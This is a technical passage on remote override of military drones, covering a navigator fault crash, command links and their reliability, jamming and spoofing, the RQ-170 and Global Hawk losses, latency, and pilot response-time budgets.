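The aircraft carried four navigators (units that measure its position and attitude), two made by Kearfott and two by Litton. When all four reported data of equal quality, the flight computer prioritized them in a fixed order: Kearfott A, Kearfott B, Litton A and Litton B. Shortly after take-off, the pilot disabled both Kearfott units, as standard procedure required, which left Litton A first in the order.

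The pilot later sent the aircraft to a waypoint with a Go To command, and it completed the turn normally. About a minute and a half after that, Litton A falsely indicated that the aircraft was rolling to the left. Three seconds later, the flight computer began rolling it to the right to correct this. Within another two and a half seconds, the aircraft had rolled about 152 degrees and was nearly upside down. It regained roll control after 17 seconds but was still diving and gaining speed, and the $79 million aircraft broke up about 34 seconds after the first false reading.

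The other three navigators were working normally. The board found that if the Kearfott units had been enabled, the flight computer would have used Kearfott A and received accurate data. It concluded that disabling them had substantially contributed to the loss. It named the false data and the navigation system's failure to detect it as the two causes, and found no evidence that human factors had contributed.

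Leaving all four units on would have saved this aircraft, but it would not necessarily have fixed the failure to detect false data. If Kearfott A had failed in the same way, the aircraft might still have followed it. Four units make detection easier in principle, because a unit that disagrees with the other three is probably faulty. When only two are running, a disagreement shows that there is a fault but not which unit has it.

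None of the commands in Molinari's list would have helped the pilot much. The flight computer has to bank the aircraft by the right amount to follow a new heading, and it was getting the bank angle from the faulty navigator. Re-enabling a Kearfott unit might have worked, but the pilot would have had to diagnose the fault and act within a few seconds.

### Keeping the protections or removing them

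These losses show the dilemma designers face over whether an override should keep the aircraft's protections. An override that keeps them usually acts through the same software and sensors as the flight plan, so it may be unable to stop a fault in either. A command for a new heading at Lone Pine would have had this weakness. An override that removes the protections can get past a false alarm, but it exposes the aircraft to every other fault they would have caught. At Boscombe Down, it also exposed the aircraft to the fault that caused the alarm.

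Designers can make overrides narrower, so that a crew removes only the protection causing trouble. Watchkeeper's 11 individual overrides work this way and are safer than Master Override in most cases. But the effects of narrow overrides can add up, as they did in the WK006 crash. The first override removed the ground-proximity abort, leaving the time limit and the later altimeter check as barriers to the crash. The aircraft still appeared to be as well protected as before, because the time limit kept working. Master Override then removed both the time limit and the altimeter check.

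Another approach is to give one simple command priority over all the others, as Watchkeeper does with the manual abort. This lets a crew change their minds after removing the protections. The abort still depends on the onboard software to carry out the climb, and on somebody realising in time that the landing has gone wrong.

The more promising remedy is to give the software independent evidence, so that false alarms are rarer and crews have less reason to override them. At the connect point, WK006's laser altimeters showed it below 1 metre, while its other instruments showed it more than 300 feet up. The software did not compare the two until much later in the approach. A mechanical switch on the nose wheel could also detect contact with the ground, but the flight computer did not use it for that. Thales had dropped a similar switch from the main landing gear, partly because such switches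 had failed on the Hermes 450, Watchkeeper's forerunner, and partly because rough airstrips could damage them. An extra sensor would therefore have given some false readings of its own, but cloud would probably not have made it fail at the same moment as the lasers.

Flight termination largely avoids the dilemma because the aircraft doesn't have to fly correctly afterwards. But it destroys the aircraft, so a termination command sent in error means losing one that was working properly.

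## The radio and satellite links that carry an override

Unless the crew set it up in advance, an override has to reach the aircraft in flight. The pilot may be thousands of miles away, so the command may pass through cables, ground antennas and a satellite on the way. RTCA's *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards for C2 Link Systems* (2023), a US standard for civil aircraft, counts ground connections as part of the command link, along with the radio path. The same reasoning applies to military aircraft, because a broken cable stops a command as completely as a jammed radio does.

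### From the console to the flight computer

A command sent by satellite typically goes through these steps:

1. The pilot enters the command, and software in the control station turns it into a message with a time stamp.
2. A ground network carries the message to an antenna, which may be in another country.
3. The antenna transmits the message to a satellite, which relays it to the aircraft.
4. The aircraft's receiver decodes the message, checks it for errors and checks that it came from an authorised station.
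5. The flight computer accepts or rejects the command, and carries it out if it accepts it.
6. The aircraft sends back an acknowledgement, followed by status reports that show its new heading or altitude.

An acknowledgement may show only that the command arrived. The pilot has to watch the status reports to find out whether the aircraft has obeyed. If no acknowledgement comes back, the pilot can't tell whether the link lost the command or the reply. Sending "fly at 20,000 feet" a second time does no harm, because an aircraft that received the first command will stay at that height. But sending "climb 2,000 feet" twice could make the aircraft climb 4,000 feet.

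A link can also fail in only one direction. The pilot can watch a problem develop but can't intervene if the aircraft can transmit but not receive, while an aircraft that can receive but not transmit will still accept an override, though the pilot has to send it without knowing where the aircraft is. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025) reproduces ICAO's international standard for civil command links, which requires an automatic alert when either transmission or reception stops. The standard also ranks messages, putting flight control commands ahead of collision-avoidance messages, air traffic control and routine status reports.

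Commands need much less capacity than video. Suppose a command takes 1,000 bits. A basic satellite telephone channel, at 2,400 bits per second, can send it in less than half a second. The same channel would need about 21 minutes to send one second of video at 3 million bits per second. A narrow link can therefore carry an override but not the video that might show the pilot why one is necessary.

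### Four kinds of link

Line-of-sight radio travels directly between a ground antenna and the aircraft, so the curvature of the Earth limits its range. For an antenna near the ground, the distance to the radio horizon is roughly

*d* ≈ 1.23 × √*h*

where *d* is in nautical miles and *h* is the aircraft's altitude in feet. That gives about 194 nautical miles at 25,000 feet and 301 at 60,000. Hills and limited transmitter power often reduce the usable range. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, a campaign group's report, gives about 170 miles (148 nautical miles) for the radio that Predator and Reaper crews use near the runway. It also describes US relay aircraft that circled high over Afghanistan to get signals past the mountains.

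A geostationary satellite orbits about 22,000 miles above the equator and stays over the same spot. It can connect a crew in the United States to an aircraft over Yemen, with a longer delay than direct radio. According to CorpWatch, once the distant mission crew takes over, Predators and Reapers use satellites in the Ku band, a range of high frequencies that can carry video. Geostationary satellites can't serve aircraft close to the poles, where the satellites are too low in the sky or below the horizon.

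Satellites in low orbit cover the poles if their orbits pass nearby, but each is overhead for only a few minutes, so the network has to keep passing the connection to the next one. An MQ-9A flew with a low-orbit satellite command link on 22 December 2022. General Atomics (2023), which makes the aircraft, said that early tests showed significantly less delay and that crews could use the link in all phases of flight, but it published no measurements with the claim.

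Low-orbit networks vary widely in capacity. Iridium, which began as a satellite telephone network, traditionally carried a few thousand bits per second on each channel, while newer broadband networks carry millions. The British Civil Aviation Authority's *C2 Link policy concept for SAIL 1 to 3 consultation* (2025) compares low-orbit broadband with mobile satellite services in the L band, a lower range of frequencies. Heavy rain can weaken the broadband signal. L-band services work well in rain but have limited capacity, per aircraft and in total.

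A fighter data link connects two aircraft, as when an F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A. Because both are in the air, their horizon distances add, and two aircraft at 30,000 feet could be about 426 nautical miles apart before the Earth blocked the signal. Link 16, the usual NATO example, carries at most a few hundred thousand bits per second, which is ample for task-level commands but leaves little room for video.

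| Link | Range | Capacity | Coverage | Exposure to interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line-of-sight radio | Up to the radio horizon | Enough for video | The area around each ground antenna | Terrain can block it, and a hostile transmitter may be closer than the control station |
| Geostationary satellite | Thousands of miles | Enough for video | Most of the world except the polar regions | Heavy rain weakens the higher frequencies, and one satellite fault can affect many aircraft |
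| Low-orbit satellite | Worldwide through a network | From a few thousand bits per second to millions | The whole Earth on some networks | Depends on frequency, and many users share the network |
| Fighter data link | Up to a few hundred miles | Enough for commands and tracks | Moves with the fighter | Built to resist jamming but used close to the enemy, and either aircraft's body can block it |

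An aircraft can receive a signal in places where an override is not dependable. ICAO's standard distinguishes the coverage area, where the aircraft can receive the service, from the service area, where the service is good enough for the operation. It requires civil aircraft to stay within the service area, which must include anywhere they would fly in a contingency. A special condition from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, similarly defines maximum range as the distance within which the link meets its specified performance, with a safety margin.

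### How civil standards measure a link

The main measures come from JARUS, a group of national aviation regulators that drafts common rules for unmanned aircraft. The British Civil Aviation Authority quotes its four definitions. In plain terms:

- **Transaction time** is the longest that a complete exchange may take before the person who started it should try something else.
- **Availability** is the probability that someone can start an exchange when they need to.
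- **Continuity** is the probability that an exchange finishes within the transaction time, given that the link was working when it started.
- **Integrity** is the probability that a completed exchange contains an error that nobody has detected, so a lower figure is better.

In an override, the exchange consists of the command and its confirmation. If the transaction time is 10 seconds and the confirmation arrives after 12, the exchange counts as a failure of continuity even though the aircraft obeyed. An undetected error can be worse than a lost message. If a fault changes a commanded heading of 090 degrees to 190, the aircraft may turn the wrong way while the pilot believes the problem is solved. Receivers guard against this with a checksum, a number calculated from the message's contents that usually won't match if noise has altered the message.

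These measures describe a link but don't set a minimum standard for it. One organisation that responded to the British consultation argued that JARUS had based its approach heavily on air traffic control, and that this approach would be excessive for lower-risk flights. The Civil Aviation Authority's *C2 Link Policy Concept* (2026), which summarises the responses, found support for the measures as a baseline but not as a rigid certification scheme. Military operators have even more freedom to set their own thresholds, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

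### What 99.9% means over 30 hours

A 30-hour Global Hawk flight lasts 108,000 seconds, so a command link with 99.9% availability would be down for 108 seconds on average. The availability figure doesn't show whether that time comes in one long gap or many short ones.

Pang, Kendall and Clarke (2025), in *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Aeronautical Communication Uncertainties*, model a link that switches at random between on and off. Its long-run availability is

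*A* = *T*<sub>on</sub> / (*T*<sub>on</sub> + *T*<sub>off</sub>)

where *T*<sub>on</sub> is the average time for which the link works and *T*<sub>off</sub> is the average length of an interruption. If the link is working now, the probability that it keeps working for a further time *t* is

*P* = e<sup>−*t*/*T*<sub>on</sub></sup>

With one interruption every 10 hours on average, the probability of no interruptions in 30 hours is e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5%, so the crew have about a 95% chance of at least one. The table compares that link with an invented one that has the same availability but fails more often and more briefly.

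| | Link A | Link B |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Average working time between interruptions | 10 hours | 16.7 minutes |
| Average length of an interruption | 36 seconds | 1 second |
| Average number of interruptions in 30 hours | 3 | 108 |
| Average total time without a link in 30 hours | 108 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Chance that an interruption breaks into a 10-second exchange | 0.03% | 1% |

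Link A has better continuity, but a pilot who needs to override may prefer link B. If a command fails on link B, the pilot can usually send it again a second or two later. On link A the average wait is 36 seconds, during which an RQ-4D at 350 knots flies 3.5 nautical miles. In the border example, a wait that long could make the override ineffective.

Most of these interruptions would end before the aircraft entered the lost-link state. ICAO's standard calls the waiting period before that state the "decision time". With a decision time of one minute, about 19% of link A's interruptions would last long enough to trigger the lost-link state. During the others, the aircraft would continue on its flight plan and the pilot could not change it.

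How much an outage matters also depends on the level of control. Pang and colleagues simulated a remotely piloted F-16 flying to two waypoints, and it completed the task less often as link availability fell. A Global Hawk needs the link mostly to depart from its flight plan, so a bad link would hardly affect whether it reached its waypoints.

The model's biggest weakness is that real interruptions are not random. An enemy is most likely to jam the link near a defended area, where the crew may also have the most reason to change the route. If all 108 seconds fall within the ten minutes when the aircraft is closest to a hostile border, availability over the whole flight is still 99.9%, but during those ten minutes it is only 82%.

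### Redundancy on NASA's Global Hawk

Designers can raise availability by giving the aircraft more than one link. NASA flew Global Hawks on scientific missions over oceans and the Arctic, where no ground station was in range. Near the base, its crews sent commands by line-of-sight radio. Further away, they used an Iridium link, with a duplicate Iridium link and a backup link through Inmarsat, a geostationary network.

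The aircraft also had a Ku-band satellite link with far more capacity than the others. NASA used it for the scientific instruments, so it was not a spare route for commands. NASA's *SATCOM Requirements and Costing* tells investigators whom to consult about the link for each mission. The Air Force has also separated the two kinds of traffic. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Global Hawk Displays Split Link Capability* describes a three-day demonstration in which a Global Hawk sent its mission data through a different satellite link from the one used for command and control. When the links are separate, either can fail while the other still works, so a pilot who still receives pictures may be unable to override the flight plan, and one who has lost them may still be able to.

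If two links fail independently and each is available 99% of the time, both will be down 0.01% of the time, for a combined availability of 99.99%. But links often share causes of failure. If each link is still down 1% of the time, but a tenth of this comes from a fault that stops both, they will be down together about 0.11% of the time (0.1% from the shared fault and 0.008% by coincidence), roughly ten times as much. Pang and colleagues likewise note that the value of redundancy depends on how common shared failures are.

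NASA's two Iridium links protected the aircraft against a broken modem but not against a failure of the Iridium network. A third link, through Inmarsat, covered that case because Inmarsat has its own satellites and ground stations. All three links depended on the aircraft's electrical power and flight computers. They also all used the L band, so strong interference across that band could in principle have affected all three.

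A command has to pass through every part of a link, so each added part lowers the link's availability. If the satellite, the ground station and the cable to the control station are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the link is available only about 99.7% of the time. An operator who buys a very reliable satellite service may still have an unreliable link if the ground network is poor.

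Switching to a backup link can also take time and go wrong. ICAO's standard requires the pilot to have enough information about the second link beforehand to confirm that it will be good enough, and recommends keeping such switches to a minimum. An operator who rents the link also depends on the provider's decisions, but the standard forbids the provider to end a link intentionally without the pilot's explicit consent. RTCA (2026) lists guidance on what agreements with satellite operators should contain as part of its work on command links.

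### Jamming, false navigation signals and false commands

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with a stronger one. It can prevent an override from arriving, but it doesn't give the attacker control of the aircraft. Designers make jamming harder by using antennas that favour signals from one direction, changing frequency rapidly, and adding links on other frequencies. Encryption doesn't help, because the aircraft must receive a message before it can decrypt it.

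Some interference is accidental. Pang and colleagues mention the aircraft's own electronics and solar disturbances, which affect flights near the North Pole most. The British Civil Aviation Authority points out that the command link can also cause interference, because its transmitter may use frequencies next to those of satellite navigation. Designers therefore have to check that sending a status report doesn't stop the aircraft from finding its position.

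Spoofing, the transmission of false navigation signals, makes the aircraft calculate the wrong position. This is a particular problem for overrides because the command link can keep working while the aircraft reports the false position. The pilot may see the aircraft on its planned route and have no reason to intervene. If the pilot does send it to a waypoint, it may fly to the wrong place. Military receivers can use encrypted navigation signals, which are much harder to imitate. The aircraft can also compare its satellite position with one from inertial sensors, which track movement without outside signals.

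A false command is a message that the aircraft accepts even though nobody authorized to command it sent it. Authentication helps prevent this by letting the receiver check who sent a message. A checksum doesn't provide authentication, because an attacker can calculate a matching checksum for a false message. An aircraft also needs encryption, which keeps outsiders from reading the messages. In 2009 US officials acknowledged that militants in Iraq had watched unencrypted video from US drones, but there was no evidence that they could command the aircraft.

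Even a genuine message can be dangerous if somebody records it and retransmits it later. The *Report of the Director on the Activities of the Radiocommunication Sector* (2023) from the ITU, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies, includes protection against such replays among ICAO's security requirements for civil command links. A time stamp or message number can provide that protection by letting the aircraft reject commands that are too old or that it has already received. All these defences depend on the operator keeping the secret keys safe and the software checking them correctly.

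### The disputed capture of an RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy US reconnaissance aircraft, and said its forces had brought it down electronically. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed the command link and then used false navigation signals to make the aircraft land in Iran as if it were landing at its base in Afghanistan. US officials acknowledged the loss but attributed it to a malfunction and rejected Iran's claim to have taken control.

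Neither government has published flight data that would settle the matter. The engineer describes a possible type of attack, but it would have worked only if the aircraft relied on navigation signals that Iran could imitate or failed to detect a conflict with its other sensors. The condition of the aircraft is weak evidence for either side. A controlled landing would explain it, but an aircraft with no working link may also come down fairly gently if its autopilot keeps the wings level. The case shows that the United States lost the ability to bring the aircraft home, but it is poor evidence that an enemy can take over a military aircraft's flight.

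### The loss of Global Hawk air vehicle 2

In the best-documented case of an aircraft obeying a command not meant for it, the command came from its own side. On 29 March 1999, the second Global Hawk built was flying over the China Lake naval weapons station in California, on the test programme's 18th flight. According to Drezner and Leonard, officials at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada were testing systems for the Global Hawk's first planned exercise and did not know that one was in the air. They transmitted the flight termination code as part of the test, and the aircraft received it and ended its flight, as it was designed to do.

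The crash destroyed an aircraft and payload worth an estimated $45 million, including the programme's only integrated sensor suite. Drezner and Leonard attribute it to poor coordination of radio frequencies between the Nellis and Edwards test ranges. The Air Force had not designed its procedures for an unmanned aircraft that flew so high. By the horizon formula, an aircraft at 5,000 feet can receive line-of-sight signals from up to 87 nautical miles away, and one at 50,000 feet from up to 275. The higher aircraft can therefore pick up any transmitter on its frequency across ten times as much ground.

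The contractor, Ryan, had decided to repeat on Monday a flight it had aborted three days earlier. According to the incident report, Ryan had not followed the notification procedures for the revised mission. Some participants told Drezner and Leonard that Ryan had followed them, and that the person who normally coordinated frequencies at Edwards was on leave that day. In both accounts, the protection depended on people passing information to each other at short notice.

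Drezner and Leonard also write that nobody could disregard the unintended command because there was no human in the loop, on board or on the ground. A pilot in the cockpit might have questioned an order to crash a healthy aircraft, but the Global Hawk's crew could not because the signal went directly to the aircraft.

Encryption would not necessarily have prevented the loss, since the officials at Nellis had the right code. A code unique to each aircraft and flight, held only by the team responsible for that flight, probably would have. But range-safety staff need termination to work when the normal command link and much of the aircraft may have failed, and each additional check could block a termination that people on the ground need. The Air Force changed its frequency procedures after the accident, which reduced the risk without complicating the termination system.

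### Removing the link

A designer who expects heavy jamming can also build an aircraft that doesn't need a link, an option the war in Ukraine has made common. In its basic form, the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone that Russia also builds, flies a stored route to fixed coordinates and crashes into the target. It has no command link to jam, although jamming can still disturb its satellite navigation. Without a link, the people who launched it can't override the programmed flight, even if they learn after ten minutes that the coordinates are wrong. At about 180 kilometres per hour, the drone needs more than five hours to fly 1,000 kilometres.

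Removing the link has other advantages for an attacker. The drone costs less, and it doesn't transmit signals that could reveal its position. Against a fixed target such as a power station, the attacker has little need to change the route after launch. The disadvantages fall mainly on other people, such as anyone who has moved into the target area since the planners chose it.

Some drones need the link for only part of the flight. By 2025 Ukrainian forces were using small attack drones on which an operator chooses a target through the camera. Software then steers the last stretch, where jamming is often worst, because the designers expect that the link may fail. The operator can abort before handing over to the software. After that, an abort works only if the designers kept a command for it and the link survives.

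Jamming has also led designers to protect the link instead of removing it. By 2025 both armies were flying large numbers of small drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries video and commands, so radio jamming can't block the operator's override. But the fibre's length limits the drone's range, usually to tens of kilometres at most, and the fibre can snag or break. Fibre is therefore useful near the front line but can't replace a satellite link on a long flight.

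Russia has added links to long-range drones that were designed to fly without them. In 2025 Ukrainian specialists found cameras and radio modems in the wreckage of some Shahed-type drones. This equipment would let an operator look for a target and change the drone's course. Early in 2026 Ukraine's government said that Russia was using Starlink, SpaceX's low-orbit broadband network, to control drones over Ukraine. SpaceX and the government then restricted the service there to registered terminals, so a commercial provider could block a Russian operator's override as effectively as jamming could.

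These changes suggest that armed forces will pay for a link when it helps them hit moving or unexpected targets. The link can also carry an abort order, but that is a by-product. Where a drone following a stored route would hit the target just as well, the ability to call it back may not justify the cost of a link.

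## Delay and the time left to intervene

Even a link that works perfectly has latency, the delay between an event or command at one end and its arrival at the other. Latency delays an override twice, because the pilot sees the aircraft as it was a moment ago and the pilot's command then takes time to reach it.

### How long the signal takes

A geostationary satellite is 35,786 km up, and radio signals travel at 299,792 km per second. If the control station and the aircraft are both directly below the satellite, a command needs at least

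2 × 35,786 / 299,792 ≈ 0.24 seconds

to go up and come down again. The aircraft's confirmation takes just as long, so the pilot must wait at least 0.48 seconds to learn that the command arrived. Near the edge of the satellite's coverage the path is longer, and the minimum rises to about 0.28 seconds each way. A satellite 550 km overhead would cut the same trip to less than 0.004 seconds, although a command to another continent would still have to cross the distance between them.

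Equipment adds to these minimum delays. The aircraft has to capture, compress and encrypt each video frame. The receiver may wait for more data so that it can correct errors, and the control station then has to decode and display the picture. If the satellite antenna is 9,000 km from the crew, the optical fibre between them adds about 0.045 seconds.

The US Air Force does not appear to have published a measured total delay for the MQ-9, so the available figures are general estimates. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* gives a typical one-way delay of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds for flights beyond line of sight, citing a Dutch report from 2005. After the signal's travel time on a geostationary link, the lower figure would leave about a hundredth of a second for all the equipment, which seems too little for video. Hobbs and Shively's *Human Factor Challenges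 of Remotely Piloted Aircraft* gives a range from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds.

In a simulation of air traffic control, Hayashi and Bridges (2022) used estimated one-way voice delays of 0.4 seconds for a terrestrial link, 0.9 for a satellite link and 2.0 for a long satellite link. A radio signal crosses 200 km in less than a thousandth of a second, so nearly all of the terrestrial delay must come from equipment. Flight commands may not take the same time as voice messages, but the examples below assume a round trip of about one second for commands sent by geostationary satellite, which is plausible, if slightly optimistic.

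There was also no agreed limit on delay to compare such figures with. *Requirements of End-to-End Delays in Remote Control Channel* (Brodņevs and Kutins, 2021) noted that without one, nobody could say definitely whether a network such as Iridium was good enough for flying an aircraft directly.

### Why delay upsets hand-flying

Suppose a pilot is rolling an aircraft into a turn at 10 degrees per second and wants to stop at a bank of 20 degrees. The pilot centres the stick when the display reads 20, but that reading is half a second old and the aircraft has already reached 25 degrees. The command takes another half second to arrive, so the aircraft stops at 30 degrees. The overshoot equals the roll rate multiplied by the round-trip delay, and a correction in the other direction can overshoot in the same way.

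Whether these swings die out depends on how strongly the pilot corrects them. In a simple model, the pilot changes the bank angle at a rate of *k* times the error on the display. If the round-trip delay is *τ* seconds, the swings shrink only when

*k* × *τ* < π/2 ≈ 1.57

When *k* = 1, a pilot who sees an error of 10 degrees corrects it at 10 degrees per second. With a delay of one second, the resulting swings gradually shrink, but they grow if *k* = 2. With a delay of 0.05 seconds, the pilot could correct about 30 times as strongly as when *k* = 1 before the swings grew. Real pilots also need time to react, which lowers the limit on how strongly they can correct, but they can anticipate the aircraft's movement, which raises it.

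Because of the delay, a pilot on a satellite link has to fly gently, or make one correction and wait to see its effect. Either method can work at high altitude. Just above a runway, a gust may require a larger and faster correction than the delay allows.

A command such as "hold here" avoids the problem because the autopilot measures the bank angle on board and makes the corrections itself. The delay then affects only the start of the orbit. If the command takes half a second to arrive, an aircraft flying at 175 metres per second begins its holding orbit about 90 metres farther on, but the orbit is just as steady. Hobbs and Shively write that delay causes the most trouble under direct manual control and less when automation controls the aircraft.

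### Local crews and automatic landing

The Air Force dealt with this delay by using separate launch crews for the MQ-9A. Munguia explains in *SLR*, an Air Force article on launching and landing by satellite, that crews avoid the delay by using line-of-sight radio for manual take-offs and landings. When Munguia wrote, most MQ-9 crews had never launched or landed a Reaper. The arrangement needs many people. The Air Force used to send about 55 maintainers, along with control stations and antennas, to support a Reaper deployment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

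General Atomics designed the MQ-9B, a later version of the Reaper, to take off and land automatically from the outset. *GA-ASI Demonstrates SATCOM Launch and Recovery Capability for MQ-9B* (General Atomics, 2018) announced the first demonstration by satellite. Pocock's *GA-ASI Demonstrates Satcom Launch and Recovery of Its Latest UAV* reports that a crew in California taxied an aircraft about 300 miles away in Arizona and started six automatic take-offs and landings. *SATCOM Launch & Recovery Demonstrated for MQ-9B UAS* (Ball, 2019) describes a complete mission the company flew a year later without a control station at the airfield. A laptop handled the checks and engine start before the distant crew took control.

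The Air Force has since brought the same method to the MQ-9A Reaper. In a 2022 exercise, it moved one from Hawaii to Guam and then Palau, and it has supported such deployments with about 10 people. Garden (2023), in *MQ-9 Satellite Launch & Recover*, recorded a crew in the United States launching and recovering aircraft in Kuwait in July 2023. Munguia writes that the Air Force will eventually stop all manual take-offs and landings, but hasn't set a date.

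Munguia also writes that crews supervising an automatic landing can intervene immediately if something goes wrong, but this can't be literally true over a satellite link. If an aircraft approaches at 100 knots, the pilot takes one second to react and the signals take another, the aircraft travels about 100 metres before it responds. A command to go around can still work early in the approach, but it will probably come too late if the fault appears just before touchdown.

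Automatic landing avoids the delay problem while it works, but it removes the local crews who could land the aircraft by hand if it failed. A distant pilot can't safely take over, because the delay that led the Air Force to use local crews remains. A former Reaper squadron commander told Pocock that without a qualified crew at the airfield, the aircraft could not land there if the automatic system failed. The remote crew would presumably have to divert it to an airfield with a qualified landing crew.

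### A simulated dogfight

Close air combat is a harder test than landing, because the pilot has to keep responding to an opponent. Thirtyacre, a retired Air Force colonel, tested 29 experienced fighter pilots in a virtual-reality simulator. They flew by hand against a computer-controlled opponent that tried to shoot them with its gun.

Each pilot flew 12 engagements, for a total of 348. Thirtyacre used six round-trip delays: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 and 1.25 seconds. Each pilot flew twice with each delay, once from a high-speed start and once from a low-speed one. In the high-speed start, the aircraft began 3.5 nautical miles apart, flying head-on at 450 knots. In the low-speed start, they began 2,000 feet apart, flying side by side at 250 knots. The pilots did not know which delay they had, and the order varied so that practice would not favour any delay.

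Thirtyacre scored the aircraft's relative positions near the end of each engagement. A score of 1 meant that the pilot was directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, and −1 meant that the pilot was directly in front of it. The average scores fell as follows:

| Increase in round-trip delay | High-speed start | Low-speed start |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1.0 seconds | −0.197 | −0.351 |
| From 0 to 1.25 seconds | −0.406 | −0.470 |

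A delay of 0.25 seconds made no statistically significant difference, and pilots often didn't notice it. With longer delays, they rolled too far or not far enough, and sometimes pointed their lift opposite to the direction they wanted. At delays of 0.75 seconds or more, they also had trouble controlling speed because the throttle and speed brakes responded late. Pilots could hold a steady turn for longer in the high-speed fights, which probably explains why scores in those fights barely changed between delays of 0.5 and 1.0 seconds.

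Pilots could still gain an advantage with a delay of 1.25 seconds, and one averaged a score of 0.668. But Thirtyacre had deliberately given them a better aircraft, which pulled up to 11 times the force of gravity while the opponent's reached at most 7.3, so he cautions against using the scores to predict who would win. Between evenly matched aircraft and pilots, he expects a 0.406 drop in score to put the delayed pilot in a highly defensive position and probably lead to a loss.

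He concludes that delays up to 0.25 seconds are acceptable for a manually controlled aircraft and that delays above 1.25 seconds are not. No geostationary link can meet the 0.25-second limit, because the signal's travel time alone is 0.48 seconds for a round trip. His estimate of typical one-way delays implies round trips of 0.5 to 2.0 seconds, so some real links would exceed the 1.25-second limit. In preliminary tests with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots often crashed into the ground. The experiment is good evidence against hand-flying a dogfight by geostationary satellite, but it provides little evidence about a pilot who gives an autopilot a heading every few minutes.

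### How long pilots take

For that kind of command, the pilot's time matters much more. NASA researchers used a method called measured response, which divides the time between an instruction or alert and the aircraft's manoeuvre into stages. In *NASA's UAS Integration into the NAS*, Fern, Rorie and Shively summarise a 2014 experiment in which pilots responded to air traffic controllers' instructions, such as a new heading, by editing waypoints, entering settings in an autopilot or flying manually with a stick and throttle.

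| Control method | Time to begin entering the change (seconds) | Time to enter it (seconds) | Remaining time (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint editing | 6 | 33 | 15 | 54 |
| Autopilot settings | 1 | 9 | 21 | 31 |
| Manual control | 4 | 1 | 22 | 27 |

The remaining time, calculated here by subtraction, was presumably spent mostly on the aircraft's manoeuvre. Using autopilot settings instead of editing waypoints saved 23 seconds, nearly 50 times the minimum round trip through a geostationary satellite. Manual control saved only 4 seconds more. Because delay also disrupts manual control the most, autopilot settings are probably the better choice on a satellite link.

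The controllers had already decided what the aircraft should do, and pilots take longer when they have to decide for themselves. In *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Fern, Rorie and colleagues had 12 active-duty RQ-4 pilots fly a simulated MQ-9 through busy airspace while answering status requests and working through checklists. When an alert warned that another aircraft would come too close, the pilots had to choose a manoeuvre and send it.

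On average, pilots began entering a manoeuvre 19 seconds after the alert. With a basic traffic display, they sent their final command after 41.8 seconds. With an advanced display, which recommended a manoeuvre and let them test alternatives, they sent it after 34.0 seconds. The paper's text gives the improvement as about 14 seconds, but these averages differ by only 7.8 seconds.

The alert came 70 seconds before the aircraft would breach the required separation. An average pilot with the basic display used 42 of those seconds, which left 28 for the aircraft to move out of the way. The published standard error implies that the pilots' individual averages had a standard deviation of about 12 seconds, so a pilot one standard deviation slower than average would have left about 16 seconds. An aircraft that turns slowly might need more.

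Kenny and Fern, in *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, studied a more urgent alert that tells the pilot whether to climb or descend. Six licensed pilots with no experience of unmanned aircraft took 10.75 seconds on average when they had to edit a waypoint. They took 12.2 seconds with a panel intended to make altitude changes quicker, although with so few pilots the difference could easily be chance. Both times were shorter than the RQ-4 pilots', probably because the alert already specified the manoeuvre. But the standard for crewed aircraft allows only five seconds, and Kenny and Fern warn that a satellite link could add up to two seconds to the pilots' times.

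### The time budget

These delays can be combined into a time budget. An override works only if

*t*<sub>detection</sub> + *t*<sub>downlink</sub> + *t*<sub>understanding</sub> + *t*<sub>decision</sub> + *t*<sub>input</sub> + *t*<sub>uplink</sub> + *t*<sub>manoeuvre</sub> < *t*<sub>harm</sub>

where *t*<sub>harm</sub> is the time between the first detectable sign of danger and the harm itself.

The aircraft in the invented patrol plan cruises at 340 knots, or 175 metres per second. Suppose that its sensors pick up the radar of a missile battery straight ahead, and that the edge of the missiles' range is 15 km away. The pilot has to turn the aircraft before it gets there. At a bank of 20 degrees, the turn radius is

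*r* = *v*² / (*g* × tan 20°) ≈ 8.6 km

where *v* is the aircraft's speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. As in the border example, the turn brings the aircraft one turn radius closer to the danger, which uses up as much distance as 49 seconds of straight flight.

| Step | Time (seconds) | Distance used (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8 | 1.4 |
| Downlink | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Understanding | 6 | 1.0 |
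| Decision | 6 | 1.0 |
| Input | 9 | 1.6 |
| Uplink | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Before the turn begins** | **30** | **5.2** |
| Manoeuvre | 49 | 8.6 |
| **Total** | **79** | **13.8** |

The input time is NASA's measurement for autopilot settings. The other three human times are invented, but the four total 29 seconds, less than the RQ-4 pilots needed even with the advanced display. The aircraft would take 86 seconds to fly 15 km, so the override works with about 1.2 km to spare.

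If the pilot edits a waypoint instead, the input takes 33 seconds and the aircraft ends up about 3 km inside the missiles' range. Signal delay accounts for only one of the 30 seconds before the turn. Eliminating it would save 175 metres. If it quadrupled, the aircraft would fly only about half a kilometre further before turning, and the override would still work. An operator looking at another screen when the warning appears could easily lose more time than that.

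Signal delay matters more when the pilot has to act within a second or two, as in the last moments of a landing. It also matters more in a dogfight, where the pilot makes a long series of quick corrections and each one arrives late. In most other overrides, the pilot takes longer to respond than the signal takes to travel, so a faster satellite link will help less than an earlier warning or a quicker way to enter the command.

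### Remedies and their limits

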